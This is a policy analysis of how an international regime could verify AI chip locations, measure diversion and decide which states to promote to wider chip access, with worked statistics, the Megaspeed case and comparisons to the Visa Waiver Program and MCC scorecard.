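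In a random return request, an official picks serial numbers from a registry, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner whose chips are in another country will struggle to get them back in time. The requests would cause an honest data center little disruption, since staff already remove chips that develop faults. At one American supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year for this reason.

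BIS has no accreditation system for auditors yet, and most of these checks would be hard to expand without one. The administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it underfunded. An international regime could accredit the auditors itself and preferably pay them from a common fund, because an auditor whom the data center hires and can dismiss has an incentive to overlook violations.

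Combining the checks is cheaper than relying on visits alone. Response-delay checks could run continuously, a suspicious reading could trigger a video tour, and inspectors could travel to sites where the tour doesn't explain the reading. Some visits should still be random, because otherwise a smuggler who fools the automatic check would never face an inspection.

### Location verification in products and law

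A response-delay check works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server at a known location sends a message to a chip and gets an answer 4 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within about 400 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. The check can tell Johor from Shenzhen, but not Johor from Singapore, which is just across a strait. It is much better at showing that a chip isn't in China than at showing which of two neighboring states has it.

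Engineers have made a rudimentary version of location checks work on H100s. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Nvidia's software is opt-in, however, so smugglers will not use it. A state that wants promotion could solve this problem on its own territory by making location checks a condition of every data center license.

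The US Congress may make some form of verification compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the committee's text allows periodic on-site audits as an alternative to a location signal and leaves the choice to Commerce. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to any promotion criterion that counts inspections regardless of whether the owner knew the date in advance.

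Industry has given mixed signals about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia staff saying in private that of course they could do it, though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

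The bill is one of three chip bills Congress has been considering for the annual defense act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on December 3 Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures. A day later, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the full text was still to come. Until the bill passes, no US statute requires a chip to report its location.

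### Chips that nobody declared

Nearly all of these checks start from a list of declared chips, which isn't enough to find hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three problems: keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already outside the system. The first two are easier because few companies make advanced chips and officials know which sites to watch. Finding hidden chips is the hardest, and it gets harder as smaller numbers of them become significant.

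Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on Epoch AI's data, report that researchers have used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers have located the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, but they looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

Size largely determines whether anyone can find a site from outside:

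- **10,000 H100s** draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment, which stands out in satellite images.
- **1,000 H100s** can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels.
- **100 H100s** fit in a 12-meter shipping container and look like nothing in particular.

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume nobody is trying to hide the data center.

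BIS's limit for remote access corresponds to about 758 H100s, far fewer than a satellite can reliably detect. To find undeclared clusters of that size, an assessor needs electricity records and whistleblowers. A promotion criterion can therefore require states to make utilities report unusually steady large loads and to protect whistleblowers. Steel mills and paper factories also use power around the clock, so inspectors would need to visit the reported sites, and many would have no chips.

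### What sixty clean checks prove

Suppose inspectors choose 60 consignments at random from everything a state has imported, trace each one, and find no diversion. If the true diversion rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. At a rate of 5 percent, the chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent, and at higher rates it is even lower. The inspectors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 5 percent, but not that it is zero.

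The calculation assumes that a check always catches a diversion. If inspectors would be fooled half the time, each check has only a *p*/2 chance of exposing one, and the chance of a clean result becomes (1 − *p*/2)⁶⁰. A diversion rate of 10 percent now gives the same 4.6 percent as before. The same 60 checks therefore rule out only rates above about 10 percent. A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of checks, then divided by the share of diversions that a check catches:

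| Clean random checks | Upper limit if every diversion is caught | Upper limit if half are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1% |

Inspectors can estimate the share of substitutions they catch by having a cooperative data center swap some chips for convincing substitutes before a visit, much as customs agencies use test shipments. Without such a test, both the one-half detection rate and the upper limit on diversion are guesses.

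Consignments also differ in size. If 20 of a state's 1,000 consignments contain half its chips, a random sample of 60 will include only about one of the 20. Someone could divert several of the largest consignments without any of them appearing in the sample. Sampling chips by serial number avoids this problem because every chip has the same chance of selection, regardless of the size of its consignment.

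Small importers have an advantage. If a state received only 80 consignments, three or more had been diverted, and inspectors checked 60 at random, they would find no diversion less than 2 percent of the time. If the 60 checks find none, the state can therefore show that it has lost at most two consignments, or 2.5 percent, whereas the same number of visits gave a limit of 5 percent in a much larger country. Another 20 visits would cover every consignment and remove the sampling uncertainty.

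### Why a count needs a denominator

Comparing states by their number of cases punishes those that trade a lot. Consider two invented states whose diversions are all known, with 500 chips in each consignment:

| | Trading hub | Small importer |
|---|---|---|
| Consignments in a year | 2,000 | 40 |
| Diverted consignments | 20 | 4 |
| Diversion rate | 1% | 10% |
| Chips lost | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The hub has five times as many cases, but a consignment sent to the small importer is ten times as likely to disappear. The rate is the fairer measure of how well each state controls its trade. An assessor also needs the total to judge the danger, since 10,000 chips can train a more capable model than 2,000 can. The importer's rate is unstable because one dishonest buyer could account for all four cases, so it makes sense to combine several years of data before drawing conclusions about a small state.

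Imports and transit trade should have separate diversion rates. A tool Epoch AI introduced in October 2026 uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chip imports, which gives assessors a starting point for the denominator. But chips that pass through a port on the way to another country may not count as imports in the port's country. If an assessor counts diversions from transit trade but leaves the rest of that trade out of the denominator, a hub's rate will look far worse than it is.

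### Failures a state tolerated, missed or punished

States with the same diversion rate may deserve very different treatment. One government may have known about the smugglers and left them alone, another may have missed them despite a reasonable effort, and a third may have caught them, charged the organizers and told the exporting state.

Cases the government tolerated should count most heavily, because they show what it will do with more chips. The evidence is usually a warning that officials received and ignored, so assessors should record the date of each warning and what followed. Cases the government missed deserve less weight, but many of them still mean that smugglers can operate there. Cases the government found, reported and punished should not lower its standing, unless so many chips were lost that no response could make up for it.

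An assessor can estimate how many diversions a state misses by comparing its cases with those that outsiders found independently. Suppose foreign investigators and journalists have identified 20 diversions, and the state's own officials had already found 10 of them. The officials apparently catch about half, so if they have found 30 in all, the true number is probably around 60. This is likely an underestimate, since both groups tend to find the careless smugglers.

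How the criteria weight self-reported and hidden cases affects whether governments report them. Suppose a state loses its tier if it has too many diversion cases, whoever finds them. If an official discovers another case, reporting it will add to the count, while staying silent will add to it only if an outsider finds the case. If outsiders find one hidden case in five, silence cuts the expected penalty by 80 percent. Reporting becomes the better choice only when the penalty for a hidden case is more than five times the penalty for a reported one. The regime will probably need both to widen that difference by forgiving prompt reports and to increase the risk of exposure by running its own random checks.

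Even if the regime forgives diversion that states report, a government can avoid finding any by not employing inspectors, and then it has nothing to report or hide. The regime therefore has to require a minimum number of random checks and treat any state that hasn't done them as unmeasured, however clean its record.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud provider, shows how hard these distinctions are to apply in practice. US and Singaporean officials have published their own accounts, which agree on most of the main dates.

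- **2024:** The US Commerce Department opens an investigation into possible export-control violations.
- **February 2025:** Singapore's police and customs service begin investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed. BIS agents conduct an end-use check there on June 24, together with Singaporean officers, and the US Justice Department later takes over the case.
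- **February 2026:** Singapore's police find too little evidence to establish that Megaspeed's former chief executive committed offenses over the declarations. They issue a warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, and Singapore bars the former executive from returning.
- **December 2026:** US prosecutors unseal new charges that mention Megaspeed.

According to *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026), no foreign government had asked for the Singaporean investigation, and Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June check. If so, the two governments investigated the same company for about four months without sharing information. Neither government has published what the inspectors found, so the check adds nothing to the public record of where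 the chips are.

The companies under investigation had bought the servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. To find out whether the servers then went somewhere else, Singapore's police needed records from abroad, including from Super Micro, the American company that supplied servers. The ministry says that Super Micro cooperated only to a limited extent and that repeated requests to the US authorities since July 2025 produced little help. The American statement does not address this complaint. If an assessor confirms it, the delay should not count against Singapore, because a state can't be expected to finish a case while the exporting state holds the evidence.

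The most serious development came in December, when prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert Nvidia-based servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Two of them were already defendants in the case about replica servers. CNA's *Chinese national faces charges in US over illegal Nvidia chip shipments* (2026) reports that the third allegedly used front companies to conceal whom the orders were for. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations. Megaspeed, which is not one of the three defendants, said in November that its business was "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

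For now, an assessor should record Megaspeed as a suspected case and leave it out of any diversion rate. The assessor could give Singapore credit for starting an investigation unprompted and for charging four people and four companies over server purchases and related offenses between February 2025 and July 2026. Full credit would be premature, because the investigation into Megaspeed and six other people is still open, and none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Malaysia's part is harder to assess, because neither government's account covers what the Malaysian authorities knew or did. If a court finds that the servers left Malaysia for China, the assessor would have to ask both states when they could first have known.

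The assessment should also cover the exporting state's conduct. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that senior House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether its investigation was halted or transferred to the Justice Department. Their claims about how officials handled the case remain under review. BIS has also added Singapore and Malaysia to its list of diversion risks without explaining how it weighed investigations like this one. Other governments could reasonably conclude that opening a case brings publicity and no reward, which could discourage the reports that the regime depends on.

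## Turning the evidence into a decision

After assessors have tested a state's enforcement, data centers and diversion record, officials have to decide whether the results justify a promotion. Two honest officials can reach opposite decisions from the same results if they combine them differently.

### Two states and three rules

Suppose assessors score each state out of 100 on the three subjects, using random checks of imported chips for the diversion score. Two invented states apply to move from capped to open access:

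| | Enforcement | Data centers | Diversion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 55 | 90 | 90 | 78.3 |
| State B | 72 | 70 | 74 | 72.0 |

State A has excellent data centers and almost no missing chips, but its customs officers rarely inspect shipments. State B is decent on every criterion. Scores for these states are meaningful only if the regime has described in advance what each score requires. For example, a 65 for enforcement might require a state to investigate every credible foreign referral and inspect a fifth of relevant shipments.

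The regime could take a weighted average of each state's scores. With equal weights and a pass mark of 75, A passes and B fails. The regime could instead set a hurdle on every criterion, a minimum score that good scores on other criteria cannot offset. With hurdles of 65, A fails on enforcement and B passes.

An average treats points on different subjects as interchangeable. A state with perfect scores for data centers and diversion would pass with only 25 for enforcement, since (25 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3 = 75. Averaging makes sense where strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Frequent location checks in data centers partly compensate for poor customs work, but they don't cover servers that a trader sends straight through the port without installing them.

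The result also depends on the weights. If enforcement has weight *w* and the other two subjects share the rest equally, A's average is 90 − 35*w*, which drops below the pass mark once *w* exceeds 43 percent. B's average stays at 72 whatever the weight, because its enforcement score equals the mean of its other two. No experiment can establish the correct weight, so the regime should set it before anyone sees the scores, to prevent officials from choosing one that benefits states they favor.

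Hurdles avoid this problem but create a sharp line between scores of 64 and 65, and they give a state no reason to improve once it has cleared them.

Under expert judgment, a panel considers published factors without a formula. A good panel would ask how A lost so few chips with such weak enforcement. Perhaps licensing officers in the exporting state had been turning away suspicious buyers. If so, A's diversion score of 90 partly reflects their work, and the score may fall once open access ends their reviews. The panel might therefore refuse A open access but raise its cap.

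That question would not have come up under any formula. But A can't predict the answer, and a panel can present a political preference as expert judgment. One safeguard is to give two panels the same files, with the countries' names removed, and count how often they disagree.

### What measurement error does

Suppose the scores in the table are the states' true scores, and that each assessment misses them by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. About two-thirds of measured scores will then fall within 5 points of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of clearing a hurdle of 65 depends on how many standard deviations the true score is from it:

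| True score | Distance from 65 | Standard deviations | Chance of clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, enforcement: 72 | +7 | +1.4 | 91.9% |
| B, data centers: 70 | +5 | +1.0 | 84.1% |
| B, diversion: 74 | +9 | +1.8 | 96.4% |
| A, enforcement: 55 | −10 | −2.0 | 2.3% |
| A, data centers and diversion: 90 each | +25 | +5.0 | Almost 100% |

B's chance of clearing all three hurdles is 0.919 × 0.841 × 0.964, or about 75 percent. It therefore fails about one time in four, although its true scores are all high enough. A passes about 2 percent of the time.

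Averaging cancels out some of the errors, so the standard deviation falls to 5 ÷ √3, or about 2.9. A's true average is 3.3 points (1.15 standard deviations) above the pass mark of 75, so A passes about 88 percent of the time. B's true average is 3 points (1.04 standard deviations) below the mark, so B passes about 15 percent of the time.

The average is less sensitive to noise, but that doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. If smugglers can exploit A's weak customs service no matter how good its data centers are, deciding by the average gives the wrong result for A seven times in eight.

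Promotion gets harder as the number of hurdles grows. A state with a true score of 72 on every criterion would clear three hurdles of 65 about 78 percent of the time, but ten hurdles only 43 percent. A regime should therefore keep hurdles for the few criteria where a failure would be dangerous on its own, and average the scores on the rest.

### Letting the costs set the bar

A wrong promotion may send thousands of chips to smugglers or expose a model's weights to thieves. A wrong refusal deprives the state of investment, gives its neighbors less reason to reform, and may push buyers toward smugglers or other suppliers. Wrong promotions are probably worse in most cases, because a refused state can apply again while nobody can recall stolen weights.

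Suppose a state deserves promotion if all its true scores are at least 65. B then deserves it and A doesn't. The regime can still set the pass mark for measured scores higher or lower than 65:

| Hurdle on each measured score | A passes (wrong promotion) | B fails (wrong refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15.9% | 3.3% |
| 65 | 2.3% | 25.4% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 74.2% |

Raising the hurdle from 60 to 65 lowers the rate of wrong promotions by 13.6 percentage points and raises the rate of wrong refusals by 22.1 points. If applicants like A and B are equally common, the change is worthwhile when a wrong promotion does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong refusal (22.1 ÷ 13.6). Going from 65 to 70 lowers the rate of wrong promotions by only about 2 more points and raises the rate of wrong refusals by nearly 49, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong promotion is at least about 23 times as harmful.

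The best hurdle also depends on the mix of applicants. If nine in ten resemble A, a hurdle of 70 is better than 65 once a wrong promotion does about 2.5 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The hurdle can be lower for capped access than for open access, because a wrong promotion to capped access puts at most the chips under the cap at risk.

Nobody can measure the harm from these mistakes precisely, but governments can at least say how many deserving states they would turn away to keep out one undeserving state. A regime that publishes this number gives refused states something specific to dispute.

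Raising or lowering the hurdles makes one mistake less likely but the other more likely, whereas better measurement reduces both. If two independent teams assess each state and the regime averages their scores, the standard deviation falls from 5 to about 3.5. With hurdles of 65, B's chance of failing drops from 25 to 11 percent, and A's chance of passing drops from 2.3 to 0.2 percent.

### The Visa Waiver Program's 3 percent limit

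The US Visa Waiver Program lets citizens of member countries visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa. It had 42 members in October 2024. Under the U.S. Code's *Visa waiver program for certain visitors*, a country can qualify only if US officials refused fewer than 3 percent of its nationals' applications for visitor visas in the previous fiscal year, or an average of less than 2 percent over two years.

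The country must also clear other hurdles, including issuing electronic passports, reporting lost and stolen ones, and sharing information about dangerous travelers. Finally, the Secretary of Homeland Security must judge that its membership would not compromise US security or law enforcement. The program therefore combines hurdles with expert judgment, and a good score on one condition never makes up for failure on another.

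The Visa Waiver Program uses a country's visa refusal rate as a proxy for how many of its visitors overstay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Adding Countries to the Visa Waiver Program* (2024), some legislators wanted to measure overstays directly, but the government had no reliable data on them when it designed the program. Israel's refusal rate ranged from 3.0 to 8.6 percent between fiscal 2008 and 2021, then fell to 2.27 percent in 2022. An estimated 0.89 percent of Israeli visitors overstayed in 2022, compared with an average of 1.32 percent for member countries. Israel's overstay rate may have made it a reasonable candidate before its refusal rate fell, though one year's figure can't establish that.

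A country can also change its visa refusal rate without changing how its visitors behave. In 2021 Romania's foreign minister, Bogdan Aurescu, said the rate would fall if people with no chance of a visa knew not to apply, according to Romania Insider's *Foreign affairs minister* (2021). The government later ran a campaign urging eligible citizens to apply for or renew visas, according to Romania Insider's *US visa-free travel possible for Romanians in 2025* (2024).

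The campaign could lower the refusal rate without reducing the number of refusals. If officials refuse 879 of 10,000 applicants, the rate is 8.79 percent. Adding 19,300 applicants who are certain to succeed lowers it to 3 percent (879 ÷ 29,300). Romania's rate fell from 17.03 percent in 2021 to 8.79 percent in 2023 (Romania Insider, *Romanian Embassy*, 2024), and to 2.61 percent a year later (Romania Insider, *US State Department announces Romania meets visa waiver requirements*, 2024). These rates can't show how much of the fall came from the campaign. The campaign wasn't improper, since the government did what the rule rewarded.

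The equivalent for chips would be the share of a country's license applications that BIS refuses. A government could lower this share by persuading universities to submit hundreds of small, safe orders. BIS could also raise the share by refusing more applications, so it would control the evidence it is supposed to judge. Random checks on chips are harder for either government to manipulate.

Romania met the limit, and the Biden administration named it the 43rd member of the Visa Waiver Program in 2025, but it was still outside the program in July 2026. Its interim foreign minister said the timing depended on political discussions and on reducing the refusal rate (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s acceptance into Visa Waiver program depends on Trump admin*). In August, sources told the Cyprus News Agency that the United States was reassessing the whole program and had added no new countries (Ανδρέου,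 2026, *Επαναξιολογούν οι ΗΠΑ το πρόγραμμα Visa Waiver, δεν έχουν ενταχθεί νέες χώρες*).

Congress did let Homeland Security admit countries just over the limit, with refusal rates of up to 10 percent, if they met every security requirement and their rates had been falling steadily. Eight countries joined this way in 2008. The law suspended this option in July 2009, until the United States could use biometric data to check 97 percent of foreigners leaving by air. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Waiver Program* (2024) reports that border officials had reached about 80 percent by 2022 and had stopped pursuing the 97 percent goal. So countries just over the limit have lost this option because of unfinished work in American airports. BIS would put applicants in the same position if it made promotion depend on a chip registry that it had yet to build.

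### The Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) is a US agency that gives large grants to relatively well-governed poor countries. Its main grants, called compacts, usually run from $100 million to $700 million over five years. Its scorecard has 22 indicators, all from outside organizations. According to the Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country passes the scorecard if it does three things:

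- passes at least 11 of the 22 indicators;
- passes the one for personal freedom;
- passes either the one for control of corruption or the one for government accountability.

This rule combines a count, which works like a rough average, with two hurdles. A similar rule for chips might require a score of at least 65 for enforcement and an overall average of at least 70. State A would fail it and State B would pass.

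A country can clear the corruption hurdle while failing on corruption, provided it passes on accountability. The board then looks closely at why the country failed. Saldinger (2025) reported in *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* that the new scorecards had loosened key criteria, notably on corruption. In a compute regime, an "either/or" hurdle could let a state qualify by passing a new smuggling law, without any evidence that it enforces the law.

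For most indicators, a country must score above the median of its income group. This avoids comparing poor countries with richer ones, but around half of the 46 countries in the lowest group will fail a given indicator however much they all improve. A country can also go from passing to failing because others in its group improved. For chips, a fixed standard makes more sense. A port can score above the median and still be easy to smuggle through, and a promotion is worth more to exporters if several states can earn it at once.

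Liberia narrowly passed the MCC scorecard for fiscal 2026. It met 12 of the 22 indicators, one more than the minimum, and cleared both hurdles, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026). Two small changes in the data could have made it fail. MCC acknowledges that its data have gaps and delays, and relies on the board's judgment to allow for them.

The scorecard seems to focus governments' attention. Liberia's finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026 to prepare the country's case, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). This is evidence of effort, though not necessarily of better government. MCC also funds smaller threshold programs for countries close to passing, generally worth $10 million to $60 million, which let it see how they would handle a full compact. A compute regime could do something similar by giving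 a state that narrowly misses promotion training for inspectors and a slightly higher cap.

Passing the Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard only makes a country eligible for consideration. The board also weighs its budget, the country's record and, since 2025, opportunities to advance "America First" priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2026) points out that the statute provides no basis for this last criterion and that there is no public method for assessing it. A government can work on its corruption score, but it can't easily tell how to do better on the "America First" criterion.

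In December 2025 the Millennium Challenge Corporation's board chose only Ecuador for a new compact. Its *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) cites Ecuador's "strong performance" on the scorecard, its willingness to reform, and the value of partnerships in the Western Hemisphere. This is more explanation than BIS gave for its list of five countries. But the paragraph on Ecuador contains no scores and no comparison with other countries that passed, so a government that was not chosen would learn little from it.

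MCC published its rules for the year on October 3 and made its choice on December 17. A state cannot reform its customs service in those eleven weeks. A compute regime should announce its standards several years ahead and keep them unchanged long enough for a state to meet them.

### Who should assess

Four kinds of assessor could do the scoring. The costs below are rough judgments.

| Assessor | Access to intelligence | Independence | Cost |
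|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier state | Best, from its own agencies | Weak, since it has companies to protect and allies to please | Moderate, and it already has licensing staff |
| Peer states | Some, where they trust one another | Mixed, since they may be friends, rivals or future applicants | Low for the regime, because governments lend the staff |
| International secretariat | Little, unless states choose to share | Fairly good, if no single state controls its budget | High at first, lower per state as applications increase |
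| Accredited auditors | Almost none | Good only if the applicant neither chooses nor pays them | High per visit, but the regime pays only when it needs them |

The supplier state knows most about smuggling and bears much of the risk, so it will want the final say on its own exports. It may also be tempted to favor its allies, as with AUKUS. Peer assessors have subtler conflicts of interest. A Malaysian official who assesses Thailand knows that promoting Thailand could draw data centers away from Johor and that a Thai official may assess Malaysia next year.

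A secretariat can apply the same standard to every state and draw on its past decisions, but its mandate needs care. Belfield wants the proposed International AI Agency to promote access to AI as well as monitor safeguards, and a body that measures its success partly by how many states gain access may become reluctant to fail them. Auditors are most useful for narrow technical work. Belfield suggests that they could receive detailed but anonymized reports on how the largest data centers use their chips. They would learn a good deal without exposing customers.

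Relying on public documents is the cheapest way to assess countries, but it reveals the least. For example, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) bases its AI governance ratings of 24 countries only on public information, and warns against treating them as a ranking. Public documents can show whether a country has a rule on reporting incidents, but not whether a server is missing. Trust would also be a problem. Contributors to the World Internet Conference report include people from Huawei and Alibaba, and Washington would be unlikely to let them advise on who may buy American chips. Other governments may equally distrust a panel of American officials.

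The assessment is cheap compared with the chips. Eight assessors working for four months would cost about $530,000 plus travel, assuming $200,000 per person per year. That is the price of about 18 chips at $30,000 each, so independence and access to intelligence should matter more than cost in choosing an assessor.

A sensible arrangement is for a secretariat to run the assessment, hire auditors for data center tests, and borrow customs officers from states that don't compete with the applicant. Each team should score the same subject in every country, so that a harsh customs expert is equally harsh on every applicant. The supplier states would make the final decision and explain any departure from the secretariat's findings.

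Intelligence needs its own channel, as in the Visa Waiver Program, where the Secretary of State nominates a country, Homeland Security conducts the final review, and the Director of National Intelligence independently assesses terrorist threats and how to reduce them. In a compute regime, supplier states could submit secret evidence separately from the scores. If that evidence changed the outcome, decision-makers should tell the applicant so in the decision and disclose as much of the substance as they can without exposing sources.

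The body that decides on promotions must also have enough members to act. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2026 that only one of the four private seats on MCC's board was filled, and that its holder was due to leave in December. Without action by Congress, the board would then lack a quorum. A compute regime could avoid this by keeping members in office until their successors take over.

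### From application to probation

The procedure below would take about nine months up to the decision. The deadlines are illustrative.

1. **Application.** The state names the tier it wants and the agency responsible. The secretariat has 30 days to confirm that the application is complete or list what is missing.
2. **Evidence file.** The state submits its laws, referral logs, inspection results, customer audits and chip records. The assessors choose which cases and customer files to examine in full.
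3. **Site visits.** Over about three months, teams visit ports, licensing offices and data centers, some of them at short notice.
4. **Provisional findings.** The state receives its draft scores in confidence, with the evidence behind each and its margin of error.
5. **Reply.** The state has 60 days to correct mistakes or supply missing evidence. A promise to reform doesn't change a score, but a reform does once assessors have seen it working.
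6. **Reasoned decision.** The supplier states publish the scores, the bar, their reasons and any dissent.
7. **Probation.** A promoted state receives part of its new access at once and the rest after a trial period.

The reply matters most when a score is close to the bar. Suppose the bar is 65 and assessors measure State B's data centers at 64, although the true score is 70. B should be able to ask for a second measurement by another team. But if states can keep the better of the two results, asking for a second measurement gives them an extra chance to pass. A state with a true score of 60 would pass about 16 percent of the time with one measurement, 29 percent if it could keep the better of two, and only 8 percent if assessors averaged them. The regime should therefore average the results. It should also remeasure scores just above the bar, because otherwise remeasurement could turn failures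 into passes but would never catch states that passed by luck.

When the regime refuses to promote a state, it should tell the state what to change. It might explain to State A that A's enforcement score was 55, below the hurdle of 65, because officers inspected 3 percent of relevant shipments and left four of nine foreign referrals unanswered. It would list the improvements that would probably raise the score to 65, and let A reapply on enforcement alone after a year if its other scores were still recent. If the supplier states had instead used a political veto, they would have to say so openly.

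Probation tests how a state behaves once licensing officers are less involved, which no assessment can measure in advance. B's audited data centers might get open access for two years while other buyers stayed under a cap. Assessors would run a fixed number of random checks on newly imported chips and compare the results with B's earlier diversion rate.

Probation also affects where to set the hurdle. If a wrong promotion would normally do twice as much harm as a wrong refusal, a hurdle of 65 is better than 60 in the example above. If probation halves the harm from a wrong promotion, 60 becomes better, so the regime can take more chances on promising states.

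The conditions for leaving probation should be as clear as those for promotion. The Visa Waiver Program puts a member on probation if between 2 and 3.5 percent of its visitors are turned away at the border, withdraw their applications to enter or break the terms of their stay. This rate measures travelers' conduct more directly than the visa refusal rate does. The program can also use probation to fix a particular fault. Belgium went on probation in 2003 because of insecure passports and problems with its reporting of lost and stolen ones, and came off after another review in 2005.

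A newly promoted state has done nothing wrong, so its probation should end automatically on a fixed date unless assessors find a specific problem. If officials had to approve the end of every probation, they could keep a state waiting for years without ever refusing it.

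## When a trusted state becomes a more powerful one

A state that completes its probation may soon have several times as many chips as it had when assessors judged it. They tested its customs service, its data centers and its diversion record, but they could learn little about what its government would do with far more compute. The worry has four steps:

1. Good conduct earns a state more compute.
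2. More compute makes the state more capable, militarily and economically.
3. A more capable state can do more harm if its government changes, or changes its mind.
4. A state's conduct under tight limits may be a poor guide to its conduct once those limits are gone.

If all four hold, a regime could work exactly as its designers intended and still increase the danger from misuse.

### Does the argument hold for compute?

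A promotion only gives a state permission to buy chips. The state, or companies investing there, must still pay for them and power them. At an assumed $30,000 each, 250,000 H100s would cost $7.5 billion and draw about 250 megawatts. The argument therefore applies mainly to states that are rich or attract large foreign investors.

There is good evidence that compute makes a state more capable. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The Diplomat objected that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained a model comparable to the best of early 2025 with just over 2,000 chips. But a state with 250,000 chips can use DeepSeek's methods too, so the example is a stronger argument against fixed compute limits than against the link between compute and capability. Extra compute may even widen a lead. *International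 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that AI systems already seem to speed up the search for better algorithms, and that a state with more compute could devote more to that search.

Not all chips on a state's territory add to its power. If an American cloud company runs 200,000 chips in Johor for customers in Tokyo, Malaysia gains jobs and taxes but not much military capability, unless its government seizes the site. An assessor should therefore count separately the chips that public bodies use, those that domestic companies own and those that foreign companies operate.

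It is less clear how much more harm a state could do with more chips. BIS concluded that even small quantities would help the armed forces and intelligence services of China and other countries of concern. On that reasoning, the first chips a state acquires are the most dangerous. For most other states, BIS worried about quantities large enough to train the most advanced models, so the danger would rise sharply only after a state had acquired many chips.

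The final step is the hardest to test, because a state's conduct under limits must be used to predict its conduct without them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study an extreme version, in which the United States gains such a lead in AI that it could threaten its rivals' survival, and the rivals must decide whether to believe its promises not to. In what they call the "power shift" problem, a government's behavior today may reveal little about how it would behave with much more power, and an aggressive government could fake restraint until it no longer needed to. In the "type shift" problem, a state's aims can change, either because new people take office or because officials want more once they can get more.

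For most states seeking promotion, the shift in power would be far smaller. An allowance of 250,000 chips is about 1 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide, and the state would still depend on foreign suppliers for the next generation. The allowance might still alarm a neighbor with 5,000 chips. Changes of government are the more serious problem because they can happen in any state. Five years of good conduct may reflect the choices of a single government, and its successor would inherit the chips.

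### Why promises weaken as power shifts

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in explaining wars. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows why the two sides may fail to reach one even when neither is lying or misjudging the other. A rising state can offer generous terms to a declining one, but nothing forces it to honor them once it is stronger. If the declining state foresees this, it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

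In Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could secure by force. For two patient states in a simple version of the model, this means that war follows if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war and *d* is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If fighting destroys 20 percent, the declining state attacks if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points (0.2 ÷ 0.8). If fighting destroys only 10 percent, a rise of about 11 points is enough.

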